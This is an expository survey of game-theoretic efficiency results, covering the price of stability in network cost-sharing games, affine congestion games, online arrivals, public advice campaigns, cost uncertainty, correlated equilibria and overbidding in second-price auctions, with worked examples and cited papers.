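If everyone links to one central player, nobody is more than two links from anybody else, and the social cost is only 3n − 2. The bad equilibrium is a large, sparse network in which every player is exactly R links from the player farthest away, where R can be any power of 2 from 8 upwards. Schlegel builds it from a graph whose points are words over a large alphabet. Two words with no letters in common are as far apart as any two words can be. Schlegel makes two copies of each word, connects copies from opposite sets whenever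 their words are neighbours, and places a player in the middle of each connection. These middle players buy the two links next to them, and the word players buy nothing.

A word player's cost is R. Buying t links might bring many players closer, but the alphabet is so large that some word always shares no letters with the buyer or with any player at the other end of a new link. That word is still at least R − 1 links away, so the buyer's cost would be at least t + R − 1, which is no less than R. A middle player's cost is R + 2. If they keep or buy only one link, their farthest counterpart is at least R + 1 away, and if they have two or more, it is at least R away, so their cost is at least R + 2 in both cases. Nobody can gain by changing their links, and since each player's distance cost alone is R, the ratio to the optimum is more than R/3.

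The ratio grows very slowly. The smallest network in the construction has 59,280 players and a ratio of about 3.3, and the next has about 120 million players and a ratio of about 6. The equilibria also depend on the exact price. A word player can buy one link for 1 and shorten their greatest distance by 1, which leaves them no better or worse off. At any lower price they would buy the link, and the network would no longer be an equilibrium. Schlegel proves that the ratio is bounded by a constant if the price falls as any fixed negative power of n, but it is not known for which other prices the ratio is unbounded. The corresponding question is also open for the original version of the game, in which players care about the sum of their distances to everyone else and the price of a link is proportional to n.

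## The price of stability: what a bound on the best equilibrium guarantees

When k players share the costs of a network equally, the worst equilibrium can cost k times the optimum. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the best equilibrium never costs more than H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times the optimum. H(k) grows about as slowly as the logarithm of k, reaching 2.93 for ten players, 5.19 for a hundred and 14.4 for a million.

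### The H(k) theorem

The game takes place on a directed network, where players can use each link in only one direction. Each link e has a fixed cost cₑ, and each player chooses a path from a start to a destination. The players pay by fair cost sharing, so the social cost is the cost of the network they build.

In Rosenthal's potential, the first user of a link contributes cₑ, the second cₑ/2, the third cₑ/3, and so on. A link with nₑ users therefore contributes cₑH(nₑ), and the potential of an outcome s is

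Φ(s) = Σₑ cₑH(nₑ),

where the sum runs over the links in use. Each of these links has between 1 and k users, so H(nₑ) lies between 1 and H(k). This ties the potential to the social cost C(s):

C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ H(k)·C(s).

Now start at an optimal outcome s* and let the players switch, one at a time, to paths that cost them less. Every switch lowers Φ, so the process ends at some equilibrium s with Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*). Putting the inequalities together gives

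C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H(k)·C(s*).

The proof doesn't depend on players choosing paths, so the theorem also holds when they choose arbitrary sets of resources. Anshelevich and colleagues extend it to links with limited capacity, and to links whose total cost rises with the number of users, provided each extra user adds no more cost than the one before. But the theorem depends on equal shares. If players instead pay in proportion to the traffic they send, the potential function no longer applies, and in some networks even the best equilibrium costs on the order of k times the optimum.

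### Four players who abandon the optimum

A network with four players shows why H(k) can't be lowered. All four start at the same point and have different destinations. Each has a private path, which costs 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2, 1/3 for player 3 and 1/4 for player 4. They can also share a path of cost 1.01 to a junction, from which free links lead to all four destinations.

The optimum is for everyone to take the shared path, at a social cost of 1.01. Suppose that a coordinator proposes this.

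| Players on the shared path | Each one's share | Who leaves, and for what price | Social cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2525 | Player 4, for 0.25 | 1.010 | 2.104 |
| 3 | 0.3367 | Player 3, for 0.3333 | 1.260 | 2.102 |
| 2 | 0.505 | Player 2, for 0.5 | 1.593 | 2.098 |
| 1 | 1.01 | Player 1, for 1 | 2.093 | 2.093 |
| 0 | – | Nobody | 2.083 | 2.083 |

When a player leaves, those who stay each pay a larger share of the cost, which gives the next player a reason to leave. The players end up with a network that costs 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12, a little over twice the optimum, even though the potential has fallen by only 1 per cent.

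No other equilibrium exists. If j players use the shared path, at least one of them is numbered j or higher and has a private path that costs at most 1/j. That player pays 1.01/j on the shared path and so prefers to leave. The price of stability is therefore 2.083/1.01, or about 2.06, and it approaches 25/12 as the cost of the shared path falls towards 1. With k players, the price of stability in the same construction approaches H(k).

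Each player saves just under 1 per cent by leaving the shared path, so players who ignored savings that small would all stay on it. If the shared path cost exactly 1, nobody would gain by leaving, so the optimum would be an equilibrium and the price of stability would drop to 1.

### What the potential method can prove

The argument works for any game with a potential function Φ that stays within constant factors of the social cost C. If Φ is always at least C/A and at most B·C, for some constants A and B, then some equilibrium costs at most A·B times the optimum. With fair cost sharing, A is 1 and B is H(k).

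The method selects an equilibrium by its potential, not its cost. It bounds the cost of the equilibrium that players reach from the optimum, and of the outcome with the lowest potential, but it can miss an equilibrium that costs less. *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (Disser, Feldmann and colleagues, 2012) gives a three-player network in which the optimum is itself an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, yet the outcome with the lowest potential costs about 1.634 times as much. So for three players on networks with two-way links, a proof that uses only the potential's minimum cannot give a bound below about 1.634, even if the true price of stability is lower.

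The method also gives only an upper bound. Showing that a bound is tight requires a game like the four-player network, in which every equilibrium is bad. The proof describes a route to a good equilibrium, but that route starts at the optimum, which may be hard to compute.

### Affine congestion games

In an atomic congestion game with affine costs, a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b. It contributes ax² + bx to the social cost and ax(x + 1)/2 + bx to the potential. The potential is therefore between half the social cost and the full social cost, so A is 2, B is 1, and the price of stability is at most 2.

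Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, start from this easy bound and improve it by adding a second condition. The outcome that minimises the potential is an equilibrium, so it also satisfies the inequality behind the 5/2 bound on the price of anarchy. Together, the two conditions give 1 + 1/√3, about 1.577, which is the exact price of stability for these games.

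Kleer and Schäfer (2017), in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games*, prove a more general version, which simplifies as follows. One can assume that every resource costs each user exactly the number of users. Let s be the outcome with the lowest potential and s* an optimal one, and let x and y be the numbers of users of a resource in s and s* respectively. Because s has the lowest potential,

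Σ(x² + x) ≤ Σ(y² + y),

and because s is an equilibrium,

Σx² ≤ Σy(x + 1).

Multiply the first inequality by 1/2 and the second by 1/√3, add them, and move everything to one side:

Σ[(y² + y − x² − x)/2 + (xy + y − x²)/√3] ≥ 0.

For whole numbers x and y, the bracket is at most (1 + 1/√3)y² − x². This is clear when y = 0. When y = 1, the gap between the two expressions is (1/√3 − 1/2)x(x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive for every larger x. When y is 2 or more, the gap is positive for every x. So the sum of (1 + 1/√3)y² − x² over all resources is also at least zero, which means that C(s) ≤ (1 + 1/√3)C(s*).

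The matching lower bound comes from a game that resembles a prisoner's dilemma. In a small version, three players each choose between strategies A and P, and a fourth player has no choice. There are three kinds of resource:

- One common resource costs each user the number of users. The fourth player always uses it, and strategy A includes it.
- Each of the three players has a private resource that costs 3.01 and belongs only to that player's strategy P.
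- For every ordered pair of the three players, one resource belongs to the first player's A and the second player's P. It costs each user half the number of users.

If m of the other two players choose A, then A costs a player 4 + m/2 and P costs 4.01 + m/2. A always costs 0.01 less, so all three choose it in the only equilibrium. Each then has a cost of 5 and the fourth player has a cost of 4, for a social cost of 19. If all three chose P, each would have a cost of 4.01 and the fourth player a cost of 1, for a social cost of 13.03. The price of stability is therefore 19/13.03, or about 1.46. It approaches 1 + 1/√3 as the number of players grows, if there are about 366 players without a choice for every 1,000 who have one.

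In affine games, the total cost of the worst equilibrium can be 150 per cent above the optimum, while that of the best is at most 58 per cent above it. Steering players to the best equilibrium therefore removes much of the possible loss, but not all of it. Steering matters even more if all players have the same start and destination and the cost functions have no constant term. Kleer and Schäfer show that the price of stability is then at most 4/3, while the price of anarchy still approaches 5/2 in large networks.

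Players who only roughly optimise raise the price of anarchy, but they make a coordinator's task easier. If players accept costs up to 10 per cent above what they could get by switching, more good outcomes become stable, and the bound on the price of stability falls from 1.577 to about 1.49. At a tolerance of 100 per cent, the optimum is always stable.

### Networks with two-way links

The H(k) bound is exact for directed networks, but the four-player example fails if players can use links in both directions. Everyone could then take player 4's private path for 1/4, go back along the free link to the junction, and continue from there to their own destination. The whole network would cost 1/4, and each player would pay 1/16. Nobody could do better alone, and the price of stability would be 1.

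In undirected networks, the upper bound of H(k) still applies because the potential is the same, but nobody knows how far it is above the true price of stability. Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues found in *On the Price of Stability for Undirected Network Design* that the price of stability for two players is exactly 4/3, compared with 3/2 in directed networks. For three players, the exact value is unknown but lies between 1.571 and 1.634, whereas H(3) is 1.833.

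Progress has been slow for larger numbers of players. Disser and colleagues were the first to prove that the price of stability is below H(n) for every number of players n, but with ten players their bound is only about 0.0005 below H(10). Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014), in *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, lowered the bound to roughly H(n/2), plus an error that vanishes as n grows.

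The proof takes the equilibrium with the lowest potential and compares it with n other outcomes, one for each player. In the outcome for player i, every other player travels along the optimal network to i's start, follows i's equilibrium path, and then takes the optimal network to their own destination. If the optimal network is in several pieces, these detours need adjusting. None of the outcomes can have a lower potential than the equilibrium, and adding up the resulting inequalities gives the bound. The improvement over H(n) approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, as n grows. For a million players, H(n) is 14.4 and H(n/2) is 13.7.

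#### A single destination

Li (2008), in *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, proved a stronger bound for games in which all players have the same destination. The price of stability is then at most a constant times log n/log log n. The short proof considers how many players share each link at an equilibrium they reach from the optimum. Let m be a number such that links with at least m users account for at least half of the equilibrium's cost, and so do links with at most m users.

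If m is large, many players share much of the network. The links they share have a high potential compared with their cost, and the potential at the equilibrium can't exceed the potential at the optimum. Li deduces that the equilibrium costs at most 2H(n)/H(m) times the optimum.

If m is small, Li uses the fact that links are two-way. Any player could travel to a neighbour's start and follow the neighbour's path from there. Since nobody gains by doing so, the costs of two neighbours can differ only by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The neighbour could likewise travel to the player's start and follow the player's path, and adding the two conditions limits the cost of the links that lie on only one of their paths. A tour of the optimal network visits all the players and is at most twice as long as the network, so adding up the conditions along the tour shows that the equilibrium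 costs at most 4m(m + 1) times the optimum. Both bounds hold for every m, and the smaller of them is at most a constant times log n/log log n.

#### A player at every node

In a broadcast game, every point of the network has a player and all players have the same destination. Earlier researchers had reduced the bound for these games to a constant times log log n, and then to a constant times log log log n. In 2013, Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli proved in *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* that the price of stability is at most a constant, regardless of the number of players.

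Bilò and colleagues prove a constant bound for broadcast games by starting at the optimal network and carefully choosing the order in which players move until they reach an equilibrium. They could not use the outcome with the lowest potential, because Kawase and Makino had found broadcast games in which it costs at least a constant times √(log log n) times the optimum.

When a player switches to a new link outside the optimal network, anyone who joins them on it pays at most half its cost. Nearby players therefore have a reason to travel along the optimal network to this player and share the link, giving up any expensive new links of their own. The new links of similar cost that survive must then be far apart, so the length of the optimal network limits how many there can be.

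This works only if neighbours were paying similar amounts beforehand, because a neighbour who already has a very cheap path would have no reason to join. Bilò and colleagues therefore even out the costs before continuing. Where one player pays much less than another, they reroute the players between them along the optimal network and onto the cheaper path. These changes don't necessarily benefit every player who moves, but they lower the potential, so the process still ends at an equilibrium.

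A bound is harder to prove for networks with a single destination when some points have no player. An expensive link may lead to a point that has no player and is not in the optimal network, so the argument about distances along that network does not apply to it. *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi, 2016) proves a constant bound for the case in which every link has a player at one or both ends. The proof temporarily adds the cheapest link at some of the empty points to the network on which distances are measured.

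| Two-way network | Upper bound | Highest known lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any starts and destinations | About H(n/2) | 2.245 |
| One destination | Constant × log n/log log n | 1.862 |
| One destination, a player at every point | Constant | 1.818 |

Bilò, Caragiannis and colleagues constructed the networks behind all three lower bounds. Freeman and colleagues consider it likely that a constant bound holds for every network with a single destination, partly because existing techniques can't produce examples in which the ratio keeps growing. That question and the general one appear to be still open in December 2026. For now, a coordinator on a two-way network with a million users is guaranteed to lose a factor of at most about 13.7, while the worst known network loses a factor of only 2.245.

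### Losses that no proposal can avoid

When the price of stability is high, even a coordinator whom everybody trusts can't lead the players to an equilibrium that costs close to the optimum. In the four-player network, the players may believe everything the coordinator tells them and still leave the shared path, because leaving saves them money. Better information or a better starting point can't fix this, since every equilibrium costs much more than the optimum.

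Schmand, Schürenberg and Strehler (2025), in *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO*, found the same problem in networks with queues. Each player sends one packet through a chain of stages, each with several parallel links. A link releases one packet per time step on a first-in, first-out (FIFO) basis. Players want their packets to arrive as early as possible, and the social cost is the time at which the last packet arrives.

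A two-stage version with 600 packets shows how the loss arises. The first stage has three quick links, each taking one time step to cross. The second has two quick links and a slow one that takes 102 steps. Three packets reach the second stage at every step but only two can leave on the quick links, so queues build up. The last packet waits 100 steps and takes one more to cross, which is still faster than the slow link's 102. No player therefore uses the slow link, and the last packet arrives at time 301.

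A planner would send about 130 packets over the slow link from the start, and every packet would arrive by time 235. But a player on the slow link would see a short queue next to it and switch. The ratio of the equilibrium finishing time to the planner's is 301/235, or about 1.28.

In the full construction, each stage has one quick link fewer than the stage before, and the slow links are always just too slow to be worth taking. As the number of stages grows, the ratio approaches e/(e − 1), about 1.582. In each game, all equilibria finish at the same time, so the price of stability equals the price of anarchy. Schmand and colleagues count only equilibria in which no player could reach any point on their route sooner, a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. They also prove that the price of anarchy for such equilibria is at most 2 on any network that consists of a chain of stages.

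To do better than the best equilibrium, the coordinator must change the game, for instance by charging for the quick links or restricting who may use them. The right change depends on whether someone will still be there to propose an outcome afterwards. For affine congestion games, in which a resource with x users costs each of them ax + b, Kleer and Schäfer give exact ratios with and without charges. The social cost excludes the charges.

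| Charge to each user | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| About 0.6a | 2.155 | 2.013 |
| a(x − 1) | 3 | 1 |

The charge of a(x − 1) equals the delay that a player causes to the other users. Each player's delay plus charge then equals what they add to the social cost, so the social cost becomes the potential function and the optimum becomes an equilibrium. However, worse equilibria also appear, and the price of anarchy rises to 3. The flat charge of 0.6a improves the worst case but gives a weaker guarantee on the best equilibrium than no charge does. A road authority that can direct drivers to a chosen equilibrium would do best with the traffic-dependent charge, but one that has to accept whatever equilibrium arises gets a better guarantee from the flat charge.

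## When the best equilibrium cannot be found, chosen or kept

A low price of stability is a good forecast only if someone can find a good equilibrium, the players hear the proposal and trust it, and they then keep playing that equilibrium. These assumptions matter a great deal in fair cost sharing, because the worst equilibrium can cost far more than the best.

### Finding a good equilibrium

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network game with fair cost sharing has an equilibrium below a given cost. To illustrate the proof, suppose that players from three groups of equal size all need a ride to the same place. Each taxi costs 3 and has seats for three particular players, one from each group. If some set of taxis can carry everyone with no empty seats, each player pays 1. Nobody would switch, because any other taxi with a seat for them is empty and would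 cost them 3. If no such set exists, at least one taxi must run with an empty seat, and the total comes to more than 1 per player. An equilibrium costing 1 per player therefore exists exactly when such a set exists, and deciding whether one does is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Players who follow their own interest may also take a very long time to reach an equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues built a network in which players who always switch to their cheapest path behave like a binary counter, with three players for each digit. Sixty players can make more than a million moves before they stop, and 120 players can make more than a trillion. This example relies on a carefully chosen order of moves, and the paper leaves open whether some other order always leads to an equilibrium quickly.

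However, a coordinator can do well without finding the cheapest equilibrium. The optimum is also hard to find, but the argument behind the H(k) bound works from any starting plan. If the plan costs C, the players never reach an outcome that costs more than H(k)·C. On two-way networks where all players have the same destination, fast algorithms find a plan that costs at most twice the optimum. If a million players start from such a plan, the social cost stays below 28.8 times the optimum, however long they take to settle.

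One-way networks are harder, because no fast algorithm can get within a constant factor of the optimum in all of them unless P equals NP. Good equilibria are still easy to find in one important case, machine cost sharing, where each player picks one machine from a personal list and the users of a machine split its fixed cost. A greedy algorithm repeatedly opens the machine with the lowest cost per unassigned player and assigns those players to it. Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos note in *The Curse of Simultaneity* that this produces an equilibrium whose cost is within a factor of the optimum that grows at most like log n. So although the best equilibrium is hard to compute in these games, a weaker guarantee still holds.

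### Players who arrive one at a time

Somebody must also get the players to adopt the starting plan. In *Non-Cooperative Multicast and Facility Location Games*, Chekuri, Chuzhoy and colleagues (2006) point out that a central authority may be too expensive or impossible to set up, and that the players may not all be present at once. They study a two-way network that starts empty. The players, who all have the same destination, arrive one by one, and each takes the cheapest path at that moment. Once everyone has arrived, players may switch to cheaper paths until they reach an equilibrium.

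In the two-link game, the first player pays 1.1 on the cheap link instead of 10 on the expensive one, and everyone else follows, so the bad equilibrium never arises. For two-way networks in general, Chekuri and colleagues proved that the ratio of the final equilibrium's cost to the optimum is at most a constant times √n·log² n. In *Online Multicast with Egalitarian Cost Sharing*, Charikar, Karloff and colleagues lowered this bound to a constant times log³ n. They also found networks in which the ratio grows at least as fast as log n.

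The improved bound rests on what a new player j can gain from an earlier player i. Write s(i) for what i paid on arrival, b(i) for the total cost of the links that i was the first to use, and d(i, j) for the cost of the cheapest path between their starting points. Player j could travel to i's start and then follow i's path, sharing i's new links with at least one other player. Since j picks the cheapest path,

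s(j) ≤ d(i, j) + s(i) − b(i)/2.

If player i had to build many new links, nearby players can connect for much less than i paid. Charikar and colleagues combine these inequalities along a tour of the optimal network to show that, when the last player arrives, the network costs at most a constant times log² n times the optimum. The moves that follow can only lower the potential, so the bound grows by just one more factor of log n.

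The constants are large, though. For a million players, the published proof gives a bound of about 19,000 times the optimum after the arrivals and more than 270,000 times after the later moves. Every equilibrium costs at most a million times the optimum, so the theorem is much more informative about how the loss grows than about its size in a real network. The theorem also assumes that nobody switches until everyone has arrived. For arrivals and switches that mix in a random order, Charikar and colleagues proved only a bound of √n times a power of log n.

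When players arrive one at a time, machine cost sharing has no useful guarantee. For example, each of 100 players can use a private machine that costs 1 or a shared machine whose users split its cost of 1.01. The first player saves 0.01 by choosing the private machine, and so does every later player. Together they pay 100, and nobody gains by moving to the shared machine alone. It would also be an equilibrium for all of them to use the shared machine, and each would then pay about 0.01. The price of stability is therefore 1, but the players end up paying about 99 times the optimum. Players can't use each other's private machines, whereas on a two-way network with free links between the players' starting points, the second player could go to the first player's start and share the private link there for 0.5. Paes Leme and colleagues show that players who anticipate later arrivals avoid the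 bad outcome.

### Advice that only some players follow

One player on the shared machine would have been enough to rescue the other 99, since the next player could have joined for 0.505 instead of paying 1 alone. Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, study how far a public campaign can exploit this effect when many people ignore it. Their model has four steps:

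1. An authority recommends a strategy to each player, whatever the players are doing at the time.
2. Each player independently decides whether to follow the advice, with probability α, and those who accept it switch.
3. The players who ignored the advice settle into an equilibrium among themselves, possibly the worst one available, while the followers stay put.
4. The followers stop obeying, and everybody switches to better strategies until the whole group reaches an equilibrium.

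Nobody has to be altruistic for long, because the advice affects the final outcome only through the position from which the last step begins.

In fair cost sharing, advice helps if any fixed share α of the players follows it. Suppose the authority advertises the optimal plan, in which k players share a link of cost c. About αk of them take the advice, so a player who ignored it could join them for roughly c/(αk). At the end of step 3, no player who ignored the advice pays more than their recommended path would cost them, and adding up the payments shows that the expected social cost is at most 1/α times the optimum. The potential argument adds a factor of H(n) in step 4, so the expected cost of the final equilibrium is at most H(n)/α times the optimum. This matches the theorem of Balcan and colleagues up to a constant factor. If one in ten of a million players follows the advice, the bound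 is about 144, which is ten times the bound for the best equilibrium but far below the bound for the worst.

In consensus games, a campaign can fail even if it persuades a large minority. The players are the points of a network, each chooses red or blue, and a player's cost is the number of neighbours with the other colour. If everyone picks the same colour, nobody has any cost. But suppose one group of 1,000 people is all red, another is all blue, and everyone is connected to all the others in their own group and ten people in the other. This is an equilibrium with 10,000 mismatched pairs. If a campaign for red persuades 40 per cent of people, a member of the blue group who ignored it has about 410 red neighbours and 600 blue ones, and so stays blue. When the campaign ends, the converts in that group go back to blue. If the campaign persuades 60 per cent, the same person has about 610 red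 neighbours and 400 blue ones, and the whole blue group turns red for good.

Balcan and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp when every player has many neighbours. Any share of followers above one half leads to the optimum with high probability. For any share below one half, there are networks in which the number of mismatches stays within a constant factor of the maximum. When players have only a few neighbours, no share below 100% is enough, because the campaign will miss some small clusters entirely.

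Scheduling on unrelated machines is the worst case. Each player has one job, which may take a different time on each machine, and a player's cost is the total time of all jobs on the chosen machine. The social cost is the total time on the busiest machine. The price of stability is 1, because some optimal schedule is always an equilibrium. Suppose there are as many machines as jobs, and each job takes 0.01 hours on its own machine and 1 hour on any other. Everyone follows the advice to use their own machine except two players, who each use the other's. If either moved back, their cost would rise from 1 hour to 1.01, because the other's job would still be on that machine. Neither moves, and the busiest machine runs for 100 times as long as in the optimal schedule. This ratio grows without limit as the 0.01 hours is shortened, even if the authority can choose which n − 2 of the n players to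 persuade.

Later papers found more games in which limited advice is enough. According to *Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games* (2011), a campaign that reaches a small constant fraction of the players brings general classes of covering and packing games close to the optimum. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, extend the idea to players who learn about the whole game, either from common knowledge or from a helpful central agency. Paes Leme and colleagues object that advertising still requires an authority that can compute good plans and that players trust to some degree. The private cost of following the advice may also matter. In the machine example, the first follower risks only 0.01. The same theorem would apply if the shared machine cost 50, but a player who tried it alone would then pay 50 times as much as before switching.

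### Small errors that accumulate

Players who reach a good equilibrium may still drift away from it. In the standard model they know every cost exactly, and the potential can never rise. Balcan, Blum and Mansour, in *The Price of Uncertainty*, let an adversary multiply or divide each cost by at most 1 + ε before every move and choose which player moves next. The price of uncertainty is the largest factor by which the social cost can rise above its starting value. Good equilibria still exist after such small changes, so any loss comes from the sequence of moves.

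Small errors can build up even for a single traveller. Consider a route with 20 stages, each offering a road that costs 1 and a more expensive alternative. The alternative costs 0.001 more at the first stage and 0.002 more at the second, and the difference doubles at each later stage. Every choice of roads corresponds to a binary number, and raising that number by one raises the cost of the journey by 0.001. If the cost of each road can fluctuate by 0.1 per cent, the adversary can always make the next number look cheaper. The traveller starts with a journey that costs 20, makes about a million apparent improvements, and finishes with one that costs about 1,069.

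This traveller accepts any move that looks like an improvement. One who looked for the cheapest route each time would never stray far from a cost of 20. Players who all look for their cheapest path are also fairly safe if enough of them make each trip, because when one of them chooses a path with links that nobody has used before, those links can't cost much more than the average cost already borne by players on that trip. In a network with 100 links, at least 100 players on each trip and costs that fluctuate by 10 per cent, the social cost can rise to at most about 3.3 times its starting value. With few players on each trip, however, fluctuations of a fixed percentage can move even these players from an equilibrium near the optimum to one that costs on the order of n times as much, which is as bad as the price of anarchy allows. One erratic player, whose moves follow no rule, can cause the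 same increase even when costs don't fluctuate.

Consensus games are fragile because miscounts can spread. In *The Price of Uncertainty for Social Consensus*, Bai and Sun (2025) arrange players in layers, each slightly larger than the last, and connect every player to everyone in the adjacent layers. Suppose three successive layers have 100, 104 and 108 players, and only the smallest has turned red. A player in the middle layer has 100 red neighbours and 108 blue ones and should stay blue, but a player who overcounts red by 10 per cent sees 110 and switches. Once the whole middle layer has switched, the number of mismatched pairs has risen from 10,400, between the first two layers, to 11,232, between the last two. The next layer then makes the same mistake. By sending alternate waves of red and blue through the network, the adversary can leave every large layer mismatched with the layers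 next to it.

Bai and Sun prove that the number of mismatches can grow by a factor of order n²ε², but no more, provided that ε is not too small compared with n. Earlier work had shown only that the maximum factor was between order n²ε³ and order n²ε. They believe the result would still hold if the adversary could no longer choose the order of moves, but they have not proved it.

In other games, a random order makes a large difference. Balcan and colleagues consider a class that includes congestion games with affine costs, and assume that each player who moves best-responds to slightly wrong costs. If the errors are below about 3 per cent and the social cost is more than five times the optimum, the next random move lowers the potential on average. The social cost therefore tends to return to within five times the optimum. This bound is twice the price of anarchy, so the result rules out a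 runaway loss but does not guarantee that players stay near the best equilibrium.

### When a mediator beats every Nash equilibrium

The price of stability can also be too pessimistic, because players who each get private advice from a mediator may do better than in any Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0.

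In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on, for a total payoff of 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, for a total of about 9.33. A mediator could instead draw one of three outcomes at random and tell each driver only their own part. Both drivers swerve with probability 1/2, and each of the two outcomes in which only one driver swerves has probability 1/4.

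A driver told by the mediator to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so obeying is the better choice. A driver told to swerve knows that the other will also swerve with probability 2/3. Obeying then gives an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and driving on gives the same, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and its expected total is 10.5. If the mediator told both drivers to swerve together any more often, a driver told to swerve would prefer to drive on.

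| Outcome | Total payoff | Optimum ÷ total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Either pure equilibrium | 9 | 1.333 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 9.33 | 1.286 |
| Best correlated equilibrium | 10.5 | 1.143 |
| Both swerve (the optimum) | 12 | 1 |

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2008), in *On the Value of Correlation*, split the loss into two parts. The mediation value is the total payoff of the best correlated equilibrium divided by that of the best mixed or pure equilibrium, which in Chicken is 10.5/9.33 = 1.125. The enforcement value is the optimum divided by the total payoff of the best correlated equilibrium, which is 12/10.5, or about 1.143. Their product, 1.286, is the price of stability over mixed equilibria. The mediation value measures how much a trusted adviser could raise the players' total payoff, and the enforcement value measures how much further someone who could give them orders could raise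 it.

Ashlagi and colleagues prove that in games with two players, two strategies each and no negative payoffs, the mediation value is at most 4/3. With a third player, or a third strategy for one of the two, it has no upper limit. It also has no upper limit when three players choose between two facilities whose payoffs never rise as more players use them. If those payoffs fall linearly, the mediation value is at most about 1.618 for any number of players, though the largest value they found in an example is 9/8. These results are for payoffs and do not carry over to games with costs.

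A mediator who gives players private advice can't always improve on the price of stability. In the four-player network where everyone abandons the shared path, player 4 would leave no matter what the others did, and the rest would then leave in turn. The bad outcome is therefore also the only correlated equilibrium.

A mediator can also do harm. *The Price of Mediation* (2014) compares the worst correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium, because real mediators may be inept or self-interested. In Chicken, a bad mediator could, with probability 1/5, tell both drivers to drive on, and otherwise tell one of them, chosen at random, to swerve and the other to drive on. A driver told to drive on expects 14/3 whether he obeys or swerves, so neither driver has a reason to disobey. Because they crash one time in five, their expected total is 7.2, compared with 9 at the worst Nash equilibrium.

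## Bad equilibria that rest on dominated or fragile choices

A common objection to the price of anarchy is that it measures outcomes nobody should expect. A few equilibria set the ratio for a whole class of games, and if sensible players would never reach them, or would soon leave them, the ratio is a poor guide to how people fare in such games.

The price of anarchy is by definition determined by the worst equilibria, even if there are only a few. Whether sensible players would avoid these equilibria depends on their supposed flaw. Players may be using a weakly dominated strategy, which is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. They may be exactly indifferent between keeping their strategies and switching. Or the equilibrium may be unstable, so that a small disturbance leads players away from it.

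### Overbidding for a single item

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Welfare is the item's value to the winner, because the payment just transfers money to the seller. Suppose Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 0, but Alice bids 0 and Bob bids 1. Bob wins and pays nothing. Alice gains nothing by raising her bid, because to win she would have to pay 1 for an item worth 1 to her. The outcome is therefore an equilibrium with welfare 0, and since the optimum is 1, the price of anarchy is infinite.

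Bob's bid is weakly dominated by a bid of 0. It can never earn him anything, and if Alice bid 0.5, he would win the auction at a loss of 0.5. More generally, Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, note that no bid in a second-price auction does better than bidding one's true value. Bob's bid can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, because equilibrium only requires each bid to be a best response to the bids the others actually make.

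Theorists usually deal with this by assuming that nobody bids more than their value. With one item, this no-overbidding assumption makes every pure equilibrium efficient. If a bidder with a lower value won, their bid would be below the highest value, so the bidder with that value could outbid them and profit.

Real bidders do overbid. *Simultaneous 2nd Price Item Auctions with No-Underbidding* (Feldman and Shabtai, 2020) cites laboratory experiments in which people kept bidding well above their values even after practice. Modest overbidding does little harm, though. Suppose nobody bids more than 10 per cent above their value. At a pure equilibrium the winning bid must be at least the highest value, so the winner's own value is at least 1/1.1 of that, and the ratio is at most 1.1. The objection is right about the infinite ratio, which needs a bidder who offers a high price for something worthless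 to him and a rival who bids less than her value.

### Overbidding for several items

The case is less clear when a seller auctions several items at once, each in its own second-price auction. Suppose bidders have submodular values, meaning that having more items never increases the value a bidder gets from adding another. Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved in *Bayesian Combinatorial Auctions* (2008) that every equilibrium then achieves at least half of the optimal welfare, provided that nobody overbids.

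The proof is short if each bidder wants only one item. A bidder could drop all other bids and bid their value v on the item they would receive in the optimum. If the highest equilibrium bid on that item is p, this earns them at least v − p. No bidder gains by switching from an equilibrium, so the bidders' payoffs add up to at least the optimal welfare minus the sum of the winning bids. Without overbidding, the winning bids add up to at most the equilibrium welfare W, and the payoffs can't exceed W either. So W is at least the optimal welfare minus W, which means W is at least half the optimal welfare.

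Feldman and Shabtai illustrate the factor of 2 with two bidders and two items, x and y. Alice values x at 2 and y at 1, Bob values x at 1 and y at 2, and neither needs both. If Alice bids 1 on y and 0 on x, and Bob does the reverse, each gets their second choice for nothing. Alice could outbid Bob for x, but she would pay his bid of 1, so her payoff would still be 1. Welfare is 2, while the optimum is 4.

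*Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* (Bhawalkar and Roughgarden, 2011) extended the factor of 2 to pure equilibria with subadditive values, where two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. When bidders know only the distribution of each other's values, the worst ratio is strictly above 2. *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (Feldman, Fu and colleagues, 2012) proved that it is at most 4 if the values are independent.

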